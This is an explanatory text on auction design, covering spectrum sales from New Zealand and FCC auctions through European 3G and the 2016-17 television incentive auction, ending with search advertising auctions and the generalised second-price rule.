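The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, used to give spectrum away. At first it held hearings, sometimes lasting years, in which applicants argued over who would serve the public best. In the 1980s it turned to lotteries, which almost anyone could enter, and received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to the telephone company Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

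New Zealand began selling spectrum in 1990 through sealed-bid second-price auctions with no reserve price. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. A student bid NZ$1 for a local television licence and got it for nothing because nobody else bid. The government had expected about NZ$240 million from the sales but raised NZ$36 million.

A reserve price would have prevented the most embarrassing results, but firms would still have had to guess where competition would be weakest, because the government sold several nearly identical television licences at the same time in separate sealed auctions. One firm bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one, for NZ$100,000, while others paid NZ$401,000 for licences that were just as good.

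### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and the FCC adopted a format that the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed. In this simultaneous multiple-round auction, first held in July 1994, firms can bid on any licence in every round. A new bid must beat the current high bid by a minimum increment. The FCC announces the high bids after each round, and bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them.

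For example, suppose three firms each want one licence. Firm 1 values licence A at 10 and licence B at 8, firm 2 values them at 9 and 4, and firm 3 values them at 4 and 6. Bidding opens at 3, and the increment is 1. In each round, any firm without a high bid makes the lowest allowed bid on the licence that would give it the larger gain, or doesn't bid if neither would give it a gain.

| Round | New bids | High bid on A | High bid on B |
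|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms 1 and 2 bid 3 for A; firm 3 bids 3 for B | Firm 1, 3 (by lot) | Firm 3, 3 |
| 2 | Firm 2 bids 4 for A | Firm 2, 4 | Firm 3, 3 |
| 3 | Firm 1 bids 5 for A | Firm 1, 5 | Firm 3, 3 |
| 4 | Firm 2 bids 6 for A | Firm 2, 6 | Firm 3, 3 |
| 5 | Firm 1 bids 4 for B | Firm 2, 6 | Firm 1, 4 |
| 6 | Firm 3 bids 5 for B | Firm 2, 6 | Firm 3, 5 |
| 7 | Firm 1 bids 7 for A | Firm 1, 7 | Firm 3, 5 |
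| 8 | Firm 2 bids 8 for A | Firm 2, 8 | Firm 3, 5 |
| 9 | Firm 1 bids 6 for B | Firm 2, 8 | Firm 1, 6 |
| 10 | None | Firm 2, 8 | Firm 1, 6 |

The outcome has a total value of 17, the highest possible, and the prices are the same as in a VCG auction. Nobody bid for B in rounds 2 to 4. If bidding for B had closed then, firm 3 would have won it for 3, firm 1 would have outbid firm 2 for A, and the total value would have been 16.

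In a real sale, firms would rather watch their rivals than bid early, so the FCC imposes an activity rule. Each bidder pays a deposit that buys bidding units, and larger licences require more units. In every round, the bidder must hold the high bid or place a new bid on licences that account for a set share of its units. If the share is 95 percent and a bidder with 100 units is active on only 76, its allowance falls to 80 units for the rest of the sale, since 76 is 95 percent of 80.

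The first sale avoided New Zealand's uneven prices, with five equivalent national paging licences selling for $80 million each. Bidders still faced the exposure problem because they could not make package bids.

### The winner's curse

Designers also had a theoretical reason to prefer open bidding. The value of a licence depends partly on future demand for mobile services, which is uncertain and affects every operator. Suppose a licence is worth the same unknown amount to five firms, and each firm's estimate is off by between −30 and +30, with every error in that range equally likely. On average, the highest of the five estimates is 20 too high. If every firm bids its estimate, the winner loses an average of 20 in a first-price auction and 10 in a second-price auction. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful firm avoids it by bidding well below its estimate, especially if it has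 many rivals.

In an open auction, firms can see when their rivals drop out and revise their own estimates. Milgrom and Weber proved in 1982 that if a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely, an ascending auction earns at least as much on average as a sealed-bid second-price auction, which earns at least as much as a first-price auction. Seeing rivals drop out can raise revenue because a bidder profits from what she alone knows. If the price also reflects her rivals' estimates, which tend to be high when hers is, she pays more in those cases and keeps less of the gain.

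Their theorem covers a single item and a fixed number of similar, risk-neutral bidders. With only two bidders, the ascending auction has no advantage over a sealed second-price auction, because the sale ends as soon as one drops out.

Open bidding does not stop firms from bidding too much. In 1996 small firms bid about $10 billion for US licences that they could pay for in instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and later filed for bankruptcy. Easy credit encouraged high bids because a firm could default if the licences proved to be worth less than it hoped.

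### Demand reduction and signalling

A firm that wants several licences can often do better by bidding for fewer. Suppose a large firm values each of two identical licences at 12, a small firm values one at 9, and bidding opens at 2. If the large firm bids for both until the small firm drops out at 9, it pays 18 and gains 6. If it bids for only one from the start, each firm gets a licence for 2 and the large firm gains 10. This demand reduction lowers revenue from 18 to 4 and welfare from 24 to 21.

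Open bids also let firms suggest such a division to one another. When Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in 1999, the operator Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five of them and 20 million for the other five. New bids had to be at least 10 percent higher than the standing bid, and 18.18 million plus 10 percent is about 20 million. Its rival T-Mobil took this as an offer to share the blocks equally and bid 20 million for the cheaper five. The auction ended after two rounds.

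In a US spectrum auction that ended in 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa on which McLeod held the high bids. Most bids in the auction were in whole thousands of dollars, so McLeod could see from the last three digits that US West was punishing it for bidding in Rochester, and it stopped bidding there.

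Cramton and Schwartz found that the few firms in that sale that regularly used coded or retaliatory bids won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and paid significantly less than other bidders. Those firms may have differed in other ways, so signalling may not explain the whole discount. The FCC later restricted bid amounts and hid bidders' identities during bidding.

Ascending auctions can also discourage weaker firms from entering. A stronger rival can always respond with a higher bid, and an entrant that wins has reason to suspect it overpaid. In the 1995 sale of mobile licences, Pacific Telephone had an obvious advantage in California, where it was already well known, and the price in Los Angeles stopped at about $26 per resident. In Chicago, where the local telephone company could not bid, the price reached $31.

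### Britain and the Netherlands in 2000

In 2000 several European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. Britain and the Netherlands both used ascending auctions, with very different results.

| | Britain, March–April 2000 | Netherlands, July 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 5 | 5 |
| Existing network operators | 4 | 5 |
| Bidders | 13 | 6 |
| Revenue | £22.5 billion (about €39 billion) | €2.7 billion |
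| Revenue per resident | €650 | €170 |

Britain offered one more licence than it had existing operators and reserved one for a newcomer, so nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands offered one licence for each existing operator. The strongest potential entrants partnered with those operators, which left Versatel as the only outsider. During the auction Telfort, one of the existing operators, threatened to sue Versatel for damages if it kept bidding. The government did not punish Telfort, and Versatel soon dropped out.

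Investors' declining enthusiasm for telecommunications during 2000 does not explain the Dutch price, because Germany raised €615 per resident in August. Germany had only seven bidders, so having few bidders does not always lead to a low price. Its bidders could compete for extra capacity as well as for a licence, and the largest operators kept pushing up the price before settling for the smaller amount of capacity.

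Klemperer, who had helped to design the British auction, argued in 2002 that entry and collusion matter more than the finer points of auction theory. He thought a government should look at an auction much as a competition authority looks at a market, asking who might compete and how they might avoid competing. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem on the value of an extra bidder supports the same priority. For sales where ascending bids would deter entrants, Klemperer proposed the Anglo-Dutch auction. When one licence is for sale, the price rises until two bidders remain, and each then makes a sealed first-price bid. A stronger bidder may bid too low in the final stage, so a weaker one has some chance of winning and a reason to enter. The British government had planned such an auction when it expected to sell only four licences.

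Designers of the US auctions replied that detailed rules can protect competition. Rounding bids makes it harder to send coded messages, and anonymous bidding makes it harder to know which rivals to punish. A sealed final stage also suits a few national licences better than hundreds of regional ones, because a firm assembling a network needs to see prices in one region before deciding what to bid in another. Milgrom also argued that resale would not soon correct a poor allocation, since US operators spent years buying up licences after the lotteries.

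Klemperer is more persuasive about the Dutch sale, where no bid increment would have raised the number of bidders from six to thirteen. The designers are more convincing about sales with hundreds of licences and no obvious shortage of bidders.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom proposed an auction that combines open bidding with package bids. In the version that regulators adopted, the combinatorial clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence and every bidder names the package it wants at those prices. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. When no excess demand remains, bidders can make final sealed bids for other packages. The auctioneer chooses the most valuable combination from all the bids and usually sets core-selecting payments.

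A firm's bids in the clock rounds limit what it can bid in the final sealed round. If a firm cut its request from two licences to one when each cost 6, its sealed bid for two can exceed its sealed bid for one by at most 6. Without this limit, firms could hide their demand until the sealed round.

Britain first used the format in 2008, and Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Canada later used it for mobile spectrum. In the Swiss auction of 2012, Sunrise paid 482 million francs while Swisscom paid 360 million for considerably more spectrum. Such price differences can arise without any error, as they can in a VCG auction, but they are hard for a regulator to defend.

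The payment rule also lets a firm raise a rival's costs. Suppose two firms compete for two identical licences. Firm 1 bids 12 for one and 16 for both, while firm 2 values one at 10 and both at 15. If firm 2 bids its true values, each firm wins one licence. Firm 1 pays 15 − 10 = 5 and firm 2 pays 16 − 12 = 4. If firm 2 instead raises its bid for both to 20, each firm still wins one licence, because their bids for one licence each total 22. Firm 1 now pays 20 − 10 = 10, while firm 2 still pays 4. But if firm 2 misjudges its rival and bids 23 for both, it wins both licences and pays 16 for a pair it values at 15.

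Levin and Skrzypacz showed in 2016 that such incentives can produce many equilibria, some of them inefficient. These incentives matter in practice because mobile operators benefit when a competitor has less money to spend on its network. After Austria's 2013 auction raised about €2 billion, the regulator said that many final bids had been for very large packages, which pushed up what the winners had to pay.

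In laboratory experiments, Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf found that the combinatorial clock auction produced lower welfare than the simultaneous multiple-round auction when bidders could choose from many packages. Bidders bid on only a small fraction of the packages, and a package auction can select the best combination only from the bids it receives.

Later versions tied the final bids more tightly to choices in the clock rounds. Denmark adopted a package auction in which winners pay what they bid. This removes the incentive to inflate losing bids but encourages firms to bid below their values. Britain returned to simultaneous multiple-round auctions in 2018 and 2021. The FCC moved to clock auctions without package bids, including the one that sold spectrum to mobile operators as part of its 2016–17 television buy-back.

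### The AWS-3 sale of 2026

The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023, and its next sale, Auction 113, ran from 2 to 23 June 2026. Seventeen bidders qualified, and after 72 rounds seven of them had won all 200 licences for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026).

The format was an ascending clock auction called clock-1, in which each item is one specific licence. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), issued with the original proposal, gives an example in which two firms want the same licence and the price is due to rise from $200,000 to $220,000 in the next round. One firm offers to drop out at $202,000 and the other at $218,000. The price stops at $202,000, and the second firm holds the licence. If a third firm bids in a later round, the second firm drops out at $218,000 and the price rises to that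 amount. Under the guide's rules, bids above $100,000 must be in whole thousands and smaller ones in hundreds or tens, so US West could not have sent its coded bids.

Most of the licences had first sold in an auction that ended in January 2015. Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B* explains that the satellite company Dish had won them through two firms, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, which turned out not to qualify for the small-business discounts they had claimed. The two firms then kept some of their licences and defaulted on the others, which went back to the FCC.

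The new sale brought in about 4 percent more than Dish had originally paid, but consumer prices had risen by far more than that since 2015, so the licences sold for less in real terms. Even so, the FCC said the bidding had beaten expectations. The average price was $2.53 per megahertz for each person in the area covered. Discounts for small and rural firms totalled $541,250, so they had almost no effect on the result.

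One potential bidder, Dish's owner EchoStar, had a reason to push up prices because it had to cover any shortfall if bids totalled less than $2.9 billion. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that a bidder backed away from about 100 licences as soon as the total passed $3 billion. Sam McHugh, an analyst at BNP Paribas, inferred that EchoStar had been bidding to avoid the payment. If so, its bids had much the same effect as the false bids that Vickrey feared a dishonest seller would insert. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, since a firm might have left because prices had passed what the licences were worth to it.

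### Two sales planned for 2027

The next US sale will be much larger. Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction* gives a starting date of 27 April 2027 and a legal deadline of 4 July. The FCC will offer 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, a range of frequencies well suited to 5G. Winners must also pay for clearing the band. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the band's current users estimate the cost of moving at $4.33 billion.

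The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band* (2026) proposed a two-stage design in July that divides the spectrum into eight equal blocks in each of 406 areas, for a total of 3,248 licences. In the clock stage, firms say how many blocks they want in each area, and the price there rises if they ask for more than eight in total. Bidding continues everywhere until no area has excess demand, and every winner in an area pays the same price per block. Winners can then bid extra for particular frequencies in an assignment stage, which gives each firm adjoining blocks whether it bids or not.

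With interchangeable blocks, firms don't have to guess which of eight near-identical licences will be cheapest. The proposed activity requirement starts at 95 percent, and the FCC could adjust it to speed up the sale. The timetable leaves 68 days for bidding, slightly less than the 71 days it took in the lower C-band auction of 2020–21.

Under this design, firms still have an incentive to reduce demand, because a firm that asks for one block fewer may pay less for all its others. The proposal would keep bidders' identities secret until the sale ends but publish total demand in each area after every round, so three national operators could still see whether bidding for fewer blocks was bringing the auction to an end. The rules also forbid applicants to discuss their bids, but firms can reduce demand without doing so.

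The FCC has chosen not to limit in advance how much spectrum one firm can buy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026) says the agency will instead review large holdings case by case after the auction. Small businesses can receive discounts of 15 or 25 percent, with a proposed cap of $25 million per firm. Judging by Auction 113, such discounts are unlikely to create a serious rival to the national operators.

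A spectrum auction can raise little when firms have no need to outbid one another. In October 2025, three operators won equal amounts of high-frequency spectrum in an auction run by Britain's regulator, Ofcom, and each paid £13 million (Ofcom, 2025). *The next 5G spectrum auction is happening soon* gives reserve prices of £2 million and £1 million for the two kinds of lot. Each operator won four lots of the first kind and five of the second, so all three paid exactly the reserve price. The result could reflect demand reduction, but it could also mean that nobody wanted more spectrum at that price.

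Ofcom has chosen a single sealed round for its next sale. Ofcom's *Consultation proposals to make ancillary legislation for the 1.4 GHz award* describes one lot of 25 megahertz, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom confirms more details for 1.4 GHz spectrum auction* reports that the sale should finish by the end of February 2027. With only one lot, firms have nothing to switch to or combine, so multiple rounds would do little except reveal what rivals think the spectrum is worth. A sealed round also gives firms no chance to signal or retaliate.

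Whether a sealed-bid auction attracts weaker bidders depends on the payment rule. Advanced Television's *Ofcom consults on spectrum auction* (2025) reports that Ofcom initially proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid. Under that rule, a weaker firm has no better chance than in an ascending auction, because the stronger firm can safely bid its full value. Klemperer's sealed stage helps entrants only because winners pay their own bids. A second-price rule would also carry the risk of very low prices, as in New Zealand in 1990, but Ofcom's *Annex 6 draft Wireless Telegraphy Licence Award Regulations 2026* sets a reserve price of £5 million.

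## The descending auction that bought back television spectrum

In the sales described so far, the government sold frequencies it was free to hand over. By the 2010s, television stations were using some of the frequencies that mobile operators wanted most, and policymakers refused to cancel the stations' licences. In its incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC therefore paid some stations to give up their channels, moved the rest into fewer channels, and sold the cleared frequencies to mobile operators.

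Mobile operators need frequencies that are free of broadcasting over a wide area. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, describe a market with stations on eight of the channels from 38 to 51. To clear that range by voluntary purchase, a buyer would need all eight owners to agree, and each could hold out for a very high price. The solution, credited to the FCC's Evan Kwerel, was to let the FCC move stations to other channels without their consent, while keeping sales voluntary. Instead of buying out the station on channel 48, for example, the FCC could buy out the station on channel 24 and move the channel 48 station there. The FCC could then clear the range with any eight sellers in the market, so the stations had to compete.

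### Why the FCC could not use a VCG auction

Ideally, the stations left on the air would be the most valuable set that fits into the remaining channels. Nearby stations interfere if they use the same or neighbouring channels, and the FCC had to respect more than a million interference constraints among 2,990 US and Canadian stations. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, report that the FCC's computers could not find the best set in a reasonable time. Both advised the FCC on the auction's design.

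A VCG auction could not have relied on a nearly optimal set of stations, because each payment depends on the difference between two very large totals. If 2,000 stations are worth $5 million each on average, the total is $10 billion. A 1 percent error in one total would change a single station's payment by $100 million, or 20 times the average station's value.

Checking whether a given set of stations fits is also NP-hard, but usually manageable in practice. Programmers can express it as a satisfiability problem, a list of logical conditions such as "stations A and B are not both on channel 20", and use software to search for a channel assignment that meets them all. The FCC's program, SATFC, solved more than 99 percent of these problems within two seconds in simulated auctions. The real auction needed about 75,000 checks.

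### Greedy allocation

An auctioneer with a reliable way to check one set can build a good set one bidder at a time, without reconsidering earlier choices. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen explain it using the example of bidders who share a fixed capacity.

Suppose the capacity is 10, and three bidders need 6, 5 and 5 units and bid 7, 5 and 5. The greedy rule ranks them by bid per unit, which is 1.17 for the first bidder and 1 for the others. It accepts the first bidder, and neither of the others fits in the 4 units left. The total value is 7, but accepting the other two bidders instead would have produced 10.

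A higher bid can only move a bidder up the ranking, so the rule is monotone. As in Myerson's setting, the auction is therefore truthful if each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The first bidder pays 6, because a lower bid would rank behind the other two.

If one bidder offers 2 for a single unit and another offers 9 for all ten, the rule ranks the first bidder higher and accepts bids worth only 2. To prevent this, the auctioneer compares the greedy set with the highest single bid and chooses whichever is worth more.

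This guarantees at least 50 percent of the maximum welfare. The greedy set and the next bidder in the ranking, who did not fit, together use more than the full capacity at the highest values per unit, so their combined value is at least that of the best set that fits. Either the greedy set or the added bidder must then be worth at least half the maximum. In the example, the two are worth 7 and 5, which add up to more than 10. If no bidder needs more than 5 percent of the capacity, the guarantee rises to 95 percent.

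The FCC had no such guarantee, because whether a station fits depends on which neighbours are already on the air as well as how much room is left. Under constraints like these, greedy methods can fall below any fixed share of the maximum.

### The descending clock

In the buy-back, the FCC paid the stations that the greedy method did not fit into the channels, while the others kept broadcasting and received nothing. It used a deferred-acceptance clock auction, in which prices only fall, a station that refuses an offer leaves for good, and the FCC accepts no offer until the end.

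Before lowering a station's price, the FCC checks whether the station could still fit alongside those that have already left the auction. If it could, the price falls and the owner decides whether to stay in. If it could not, or if the software finds no answer in time, the price freezes, and the FCC buys the station at that price if the auction ends there.

Suppose three stations are worth 10, 20 and 30 to their owners, only one channel is left, and no two of them can share it. The FCC's offer to each station starts at 50 and falls. At 30 the third station leaves the auction and takes the channel. The other two no longer fit, so their prices freeze and the FCC pays them 30 each. The most valuable station stays on the air, and the payments are the same as in a VCG auction.

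In the real auction, each station's offer was a common base price multiplied by the station's score. The score rose with the number of viewers the station reached and the number of other stations it could interfere with. The base price started at $900 and the highest score was 1 million, so the largest opening offer was $900 million.

A higher score keeps a station in the auction longer, which helps if that station would block several others. Suppose three stations stand in a row and are worth 20, 30 and 20. The outer two can share the only channel, but neither can share it with the middle one. If all three receive the same offers, the middle station leaves first, at 30, and the FCC has to buy the outer two, which are worth 40 together. If the middle station's offers are twice as high, the outer stations leave first, at 20, and the FCC pays 40 for the middle one, which is worth 30.

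No fixed scores work for every set of values. If the stations were worth 20, 30 and 5, the same scores would lead the FCC to buy the middle station, even though the outer two are worth only 25 together.

### Why honest bidding is obvious

Consider an owner whose station is worth 20 to her. If she leaves the auction, she keeps the station and gains nothing. When the offer is 25, staying cannot be worse than leaving, because she can still leave whenever the FCC tries to lower the price. When the offer is 18, any sale that results from staying will be at a loss, because the price never rises.

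In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li called strategies that are this easy to recognise "obviously dominant". A strategy qualifies if, at any point where a bidder might depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing.

Honest bidding in a sealed second-price auction does not meet this test. A bidder with a value of 10 who bids 12 might win at a price of 3 and gain 7, while an honest bid might lose and gain nothing. To see that bidding 10 is still best, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid in turn. Milgrom and Segal cite laboratory experiments in which people often misbid in sealed second-price auctions but bid honestly in ascending ones.

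In the clock auction, an owner did not need to understand the scores or the software, or even trust the FCC to follow its own pricing rule. The designers thought this essential because they needed hundreds of small broadcasters to take part, and few of them would hire expensive advisers.

The same reasoning limits collusion. If several owners agree to depart from honest bidding, the first one to do so can't get anything better than honest bidding would have given her. At least one member of any group therefore gains nothing from the plan.

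A VCG auction lacks this protection. If the stations in the row are worth 10, 30 and 10, it buys the outer two and pays each 30 − 10 = 20. If both owners claim a value of zero, each receives 30. In the clock auction that offers the middle station twice as much as the others, the middle station leaves when its price falls to 30. The outer two then receive 15 each, and neither can raise that amount by bidding differently. The FCC also spends 30 in total, instead of the 40 it would pay in a VCG auction with truthful bids.

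The protection depends on the owners being unable to pay one another. If the stations are worth 10, 20 and 30, the third owner could leave at the opening price of 50 instead of waiting for the price to fall to 30. This would cost her nothing and raise the payments to the other two owners from 30 to 50, so she would do it for a share of the money.

### The result

The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz, then lowered its target until the mobile operators' bids covered the payments to stations and certain other costs. A clock auction allows this because prices can start falling again once more channels are available for television. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals for each stage.

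| Stage | Spectrum to clear (megahertz) | Payments stations required | Mobile operators' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Bidding ran from 29 March 2016 to 30 March 2017. The auction cleared 84 megahertz, of which the FCC sold 70 as mobile licences and left 14 for unlicensed use. More than $7 billion went to the US Treasury.

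Viewers lost few stations. Of the 175 stations that received money, 30 moved to a lower band and 133 arranged to share another station's channel, according to TechSpot. Urgent Communications' *T-Mobile leads bidding in FCC's 600 MHz incentive auction* reports that only 12 planned to stop broadcasting over the air.

Mobile operators paid almost twice what the stations accepted, which is good evidence that the spectrum moved to a more valuable use. The price difference does not show that the FCC bought the right stations or paid as little as it could have. Fortune (2017) reported that Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, wanted a significant review of how the auction's rules and design had affected the results, though he did not consider the auction a failure.

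### Comparing the clock with the optimum

Researchers could compare the clock auction with the optimum only on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Milgrom and Segal describe five simulations with 202 stations in and around New York City, where interference is among the densest in the country. The clock auction bought stations worth on average 5 percent more, and at most 10 percent more, than the least valuable set that would have cleared the same spectrum. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen accordingly put the greedy method's performance at 95 percent of the optimum.

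The clock auction also paid stations 24 percent less on average than a VCG auction would have. It took about an hour and a half of computing time, compared with more than 90 days for the VCG auction. In these simulations, every station was assumed to have a separate owner who bid honestly. Five runs in one region are also not enough to establish how close the national auction came to the optimum.

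In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2024) later ran nationwide simulations to compare versions of the clock auction. They used two models of station values, one based on bids the FCC released two years after the sale. The ranges in the table cover averages under both models.

| Comparison | Payments to stations | Value of stations bought |
|---|---|---|
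| Best off-the-shelf software instead of SATFC | 22–45% higher | 22–45% higher |
| Leaving out the lower television bands | 23–32% higher | 5–12% higher |
| Four stages instead of starting at the final target | 4–50% higher | 5–26% higher |

Better software matters because a station's price stops falling whenever the program fails to find a channel assignment that exists. The FCC then pays too much for that station, and may buy a station that could have stayed on the air.

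A station could also accept a smaller payment to move to the lower bands, known as VHF, instead of going off the air. With this extra choice, honest bidding is no longer obviously best for owners. Space in the VHF bands might also run out, and only 13 percent of bids to move to the upper VHF band succeeded. The estimated saving therefore depends on the assumption that owners always chose the offer that looked best at the time.

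Extra stages raise costs because a station that leaves during a hopeless early stage keeps its right to a channel and can then block a more valuable neighbour when the FCC lowers its target. Newman and colleagues propose holding the mobile operators' auction first at each target, and ending the purchase of stations as soon as its cost exceeds what the operators have offered. In simulations without the lower bands, this came within about 1 percent of the result of knowing the right target in advance. In the real auction, the cost of stations with frozen prices passed $50 billion in the first round, more than double what mobile operators later offered, but the FCC still spent a month finishing that stage.

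Owners of stations with fewer viewers were likely to accept less, so offering them less follows Myerson's idea of handicapping strong bidders. In simulations that included the lower bands, these lower offers reduced payments under one model of station values and raised them under the other, so the simulations did not settle whether the FCC should have made them.

### Owners who held stations back

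The argument for honest bidding assumes that each bidder has only one station to sell. In the example with stations worth 10, 20 and 30, suppose one firm owns the first two. If it bids honestly, it sells each for 30 and gains 30 in total. If it instead keeps the station worth 20 out of the auction, that station takes the only channel, the other two prices freeze at 50, and the firm gains 40 by selling the station worth 10.

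The FCC then pays 100 instead of 60, and stations worth 40 go off the air instead of stations worth 30. The firm gains by leaving early, which is the seller's version of demand reduction in ascending auctions.

Doraszelski and colleagues found that many firms owned several stations in one market, and that private equity firms had bought more stations after the FCC announced its plans. They estimated the value of every station and simulated the bidding with and without firms holding stations back. Withholding raised total payments by 13.5 percent when the target was 84 megahertz and by 42.4 percent when it was 126 megahertz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much, in percentage terms, as the firms that withheld stations.

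If withholding raised the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid by the lower percentage, it would account for about $1.2 billion of that total. Even the higher percentage, 42.4 percent, cannot explain why the first stage failed. Without that increase, stations would still have required about $61 billion, far more than the $23.1 billion that mobile operators offered.

These estimates come from a model that predicted much lower payments than the FCC made. Doraszelski and colleagues trace much of the gap to the simplifying assumptions that every eligible station takes part and that firms withhold stations only within a region. They argue that both assumptions make their estimates too low.

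The private equity firms' behaviour fits the theory. They sold 40 percent of their new stations in the auction, usually at a large profit, and sold another 54 percent soon afterwards at a loss. The released records also show that 40 percent of chain-owned stations took part, compared with 54 percent of independent ones. But chains may have valued their stations more as businesses, so their lower participation does not prove that they were withholding stations.

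Milgrom and Segal reply that the problem grew after the design was largely complete, as investors bought up stations. They had prioritized attracting small broadcasters, most of whom planned to sell at most one station in any market. Known truthful mechanisms for sellers with several items had guarantees too weak to be useful at this scale. They call the effect of market power an empirical question and note that secrecy about the bids makes it hard to answer.

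This explains why the FCC chose the design but does not contradict the estimates. The FCC has since released the bids. Doraszelski and colleagues also simulated a less drastic remedy, a rule that stops a firm from withdrawing only the stations likely to earn little while leaving its more lucrative ones in the auction. The rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the increase in payments, depending on how much spectrum the FCC wanted to clear.

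## Auctions for advertising next to search results

A search engine runs an auction nearly every time someone types a query that advertisers care about, whereas the US government bought back its television spectrum only once. Advertisers bid on keywords in advance, and a bid stays in force until the advertiser changes it. When a user searches for "Hawaii", the search engine uses the current bids on that word to rank the advertisements, then shows them beside the ordinary results. Advertisements near the top get more clicks, so advertisers compete for position.

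An advertiser pays only when a user clicks its ad. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, describe this as a middle ground between paying per sale, which advertisers would prefer, and paying per showing, which search engines would prefer. Each advertiser bids a single amount per click, although several positions are for sale. One bid is enough if a click is worth the same in every position, because a position's value is then the value per click times the number of clicks.

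### First-price bidding in cycles

Overture, later part of Yahoo, began selling clicks by auction in 1997 and charged each advertiser its own bid. Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. An airline values a click at $10, a hotel at $4 and a tour guide at $2.

If the hotel bids $2.01 to be sure of beating the guide, the airline needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position. The hotel then does better to bid $2.03, the airline answers with $2.04, and so on. Once the top position costs more than about $3, the hotel prefers to drop back to $2.01, where it gains $1.99 on each of 100 clicks. The bids then start rising again, so no set of bids is stable.

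Advertisers responded by paying for software that changed their bids automatically. Edelman and colleagues point out that revenue could collapse if only one advertiser had fast software. If the airline could outbid the hotel within seconds, the hotel would have no reason to bid more than $2.01. The search engine would earn about $2 a click, even if clicks were worth far more to both advertisers.

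### The generalised second-price auction

In February 2002, Google introduced a different payment rule, the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which Overture later adopted. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would keep its position. In the simplest version, this is the next bid down plus a cent (the examples here ignore the cent). With one position, the GSP is an ordinary second-price auction. More than 98 percent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 came from GSP auctions.

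If all three advertisers bid their values, the airline pays $4 for each of 200 clicks and the hotel pays $2 for each of 100, for a total of $1,000 an hour. The VCG auction would instead charge each winner for the loss it causes the others. Because of the airline, the hotel moves down and loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the guide drops off the page and loses 100 clicks worth $2 each. The airline therefore pays $600, the hotel still pays $200, and total revenue is $800.

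| Auction | Bids | Airline pays | Hotel pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | 10, 4, 2 (honest) | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| VCG | 10, 4, 2 (honest) | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| GSP | 10, 3, 2 | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| VCG | 10, 3, 2 | $500 | $200 | $700 |

For the same bids, no advertiser pays less under the GSP than under VCG. The GSP charges the airline the hotel's bid for each of the 200 clicks, while VCG charges that amount only for the 100 extra clicks the top position brings.

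Google's advertising material at the time referred to Vickrey, but the GSP lacks the main virtue of his auction, truthfulness. Suppose the lower position gets 199 clicks instead of 100. If everyone bids honestly, the airline gains $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it falls to the lower position, pays $2 a click and gains $8 on each of 199 clicks, or $1,592. Honest bidding is an equilibrium when the lower position gets 100 clicks, but an advertiser needs to know its rivals' bids to see that.

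### Where the bids settle

Edelman and colleagues asked where advertisers' bids would settle. They assumed that by then advertisers had learned one another's values, and that none could gain by changing only its own bid. Many outcomes meet both conditions, so the researchers added a third.

An advertiser can raise its bid to just below the bid above it, which raises the price its rival pays without changing its own. The rival's strongest response is to bid slightly less, so that the two swap places. If the lower advertiser would gain from the swap, it has a reason to provoke one. Bids can settle only when no advertiser would rather have the position just above its own at the price the rival there pays. Edelman and colleagues call such equilibria locally envy-free. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, found them independently.

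The cheapest of these equilibria for advertisers can be worked out from the bottom of the page. The guide bids its value, $2. The hotel then gains $2 on each of 100 clicks in the lower position, or $200. It would gain the same in the top position at $3 a click, so it bids $3. The airline can bid anything higher. In general, if α is the number of clicks in a position, the advertiser in position i with value v bids

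b(i) = v − (α(i)/α(i−1)) × (v − b(i+1)).

The advertiser subtracts the second term because it already has a fairly good position. If the lower position gets 199 clicks, the hotel bids only $2.01.

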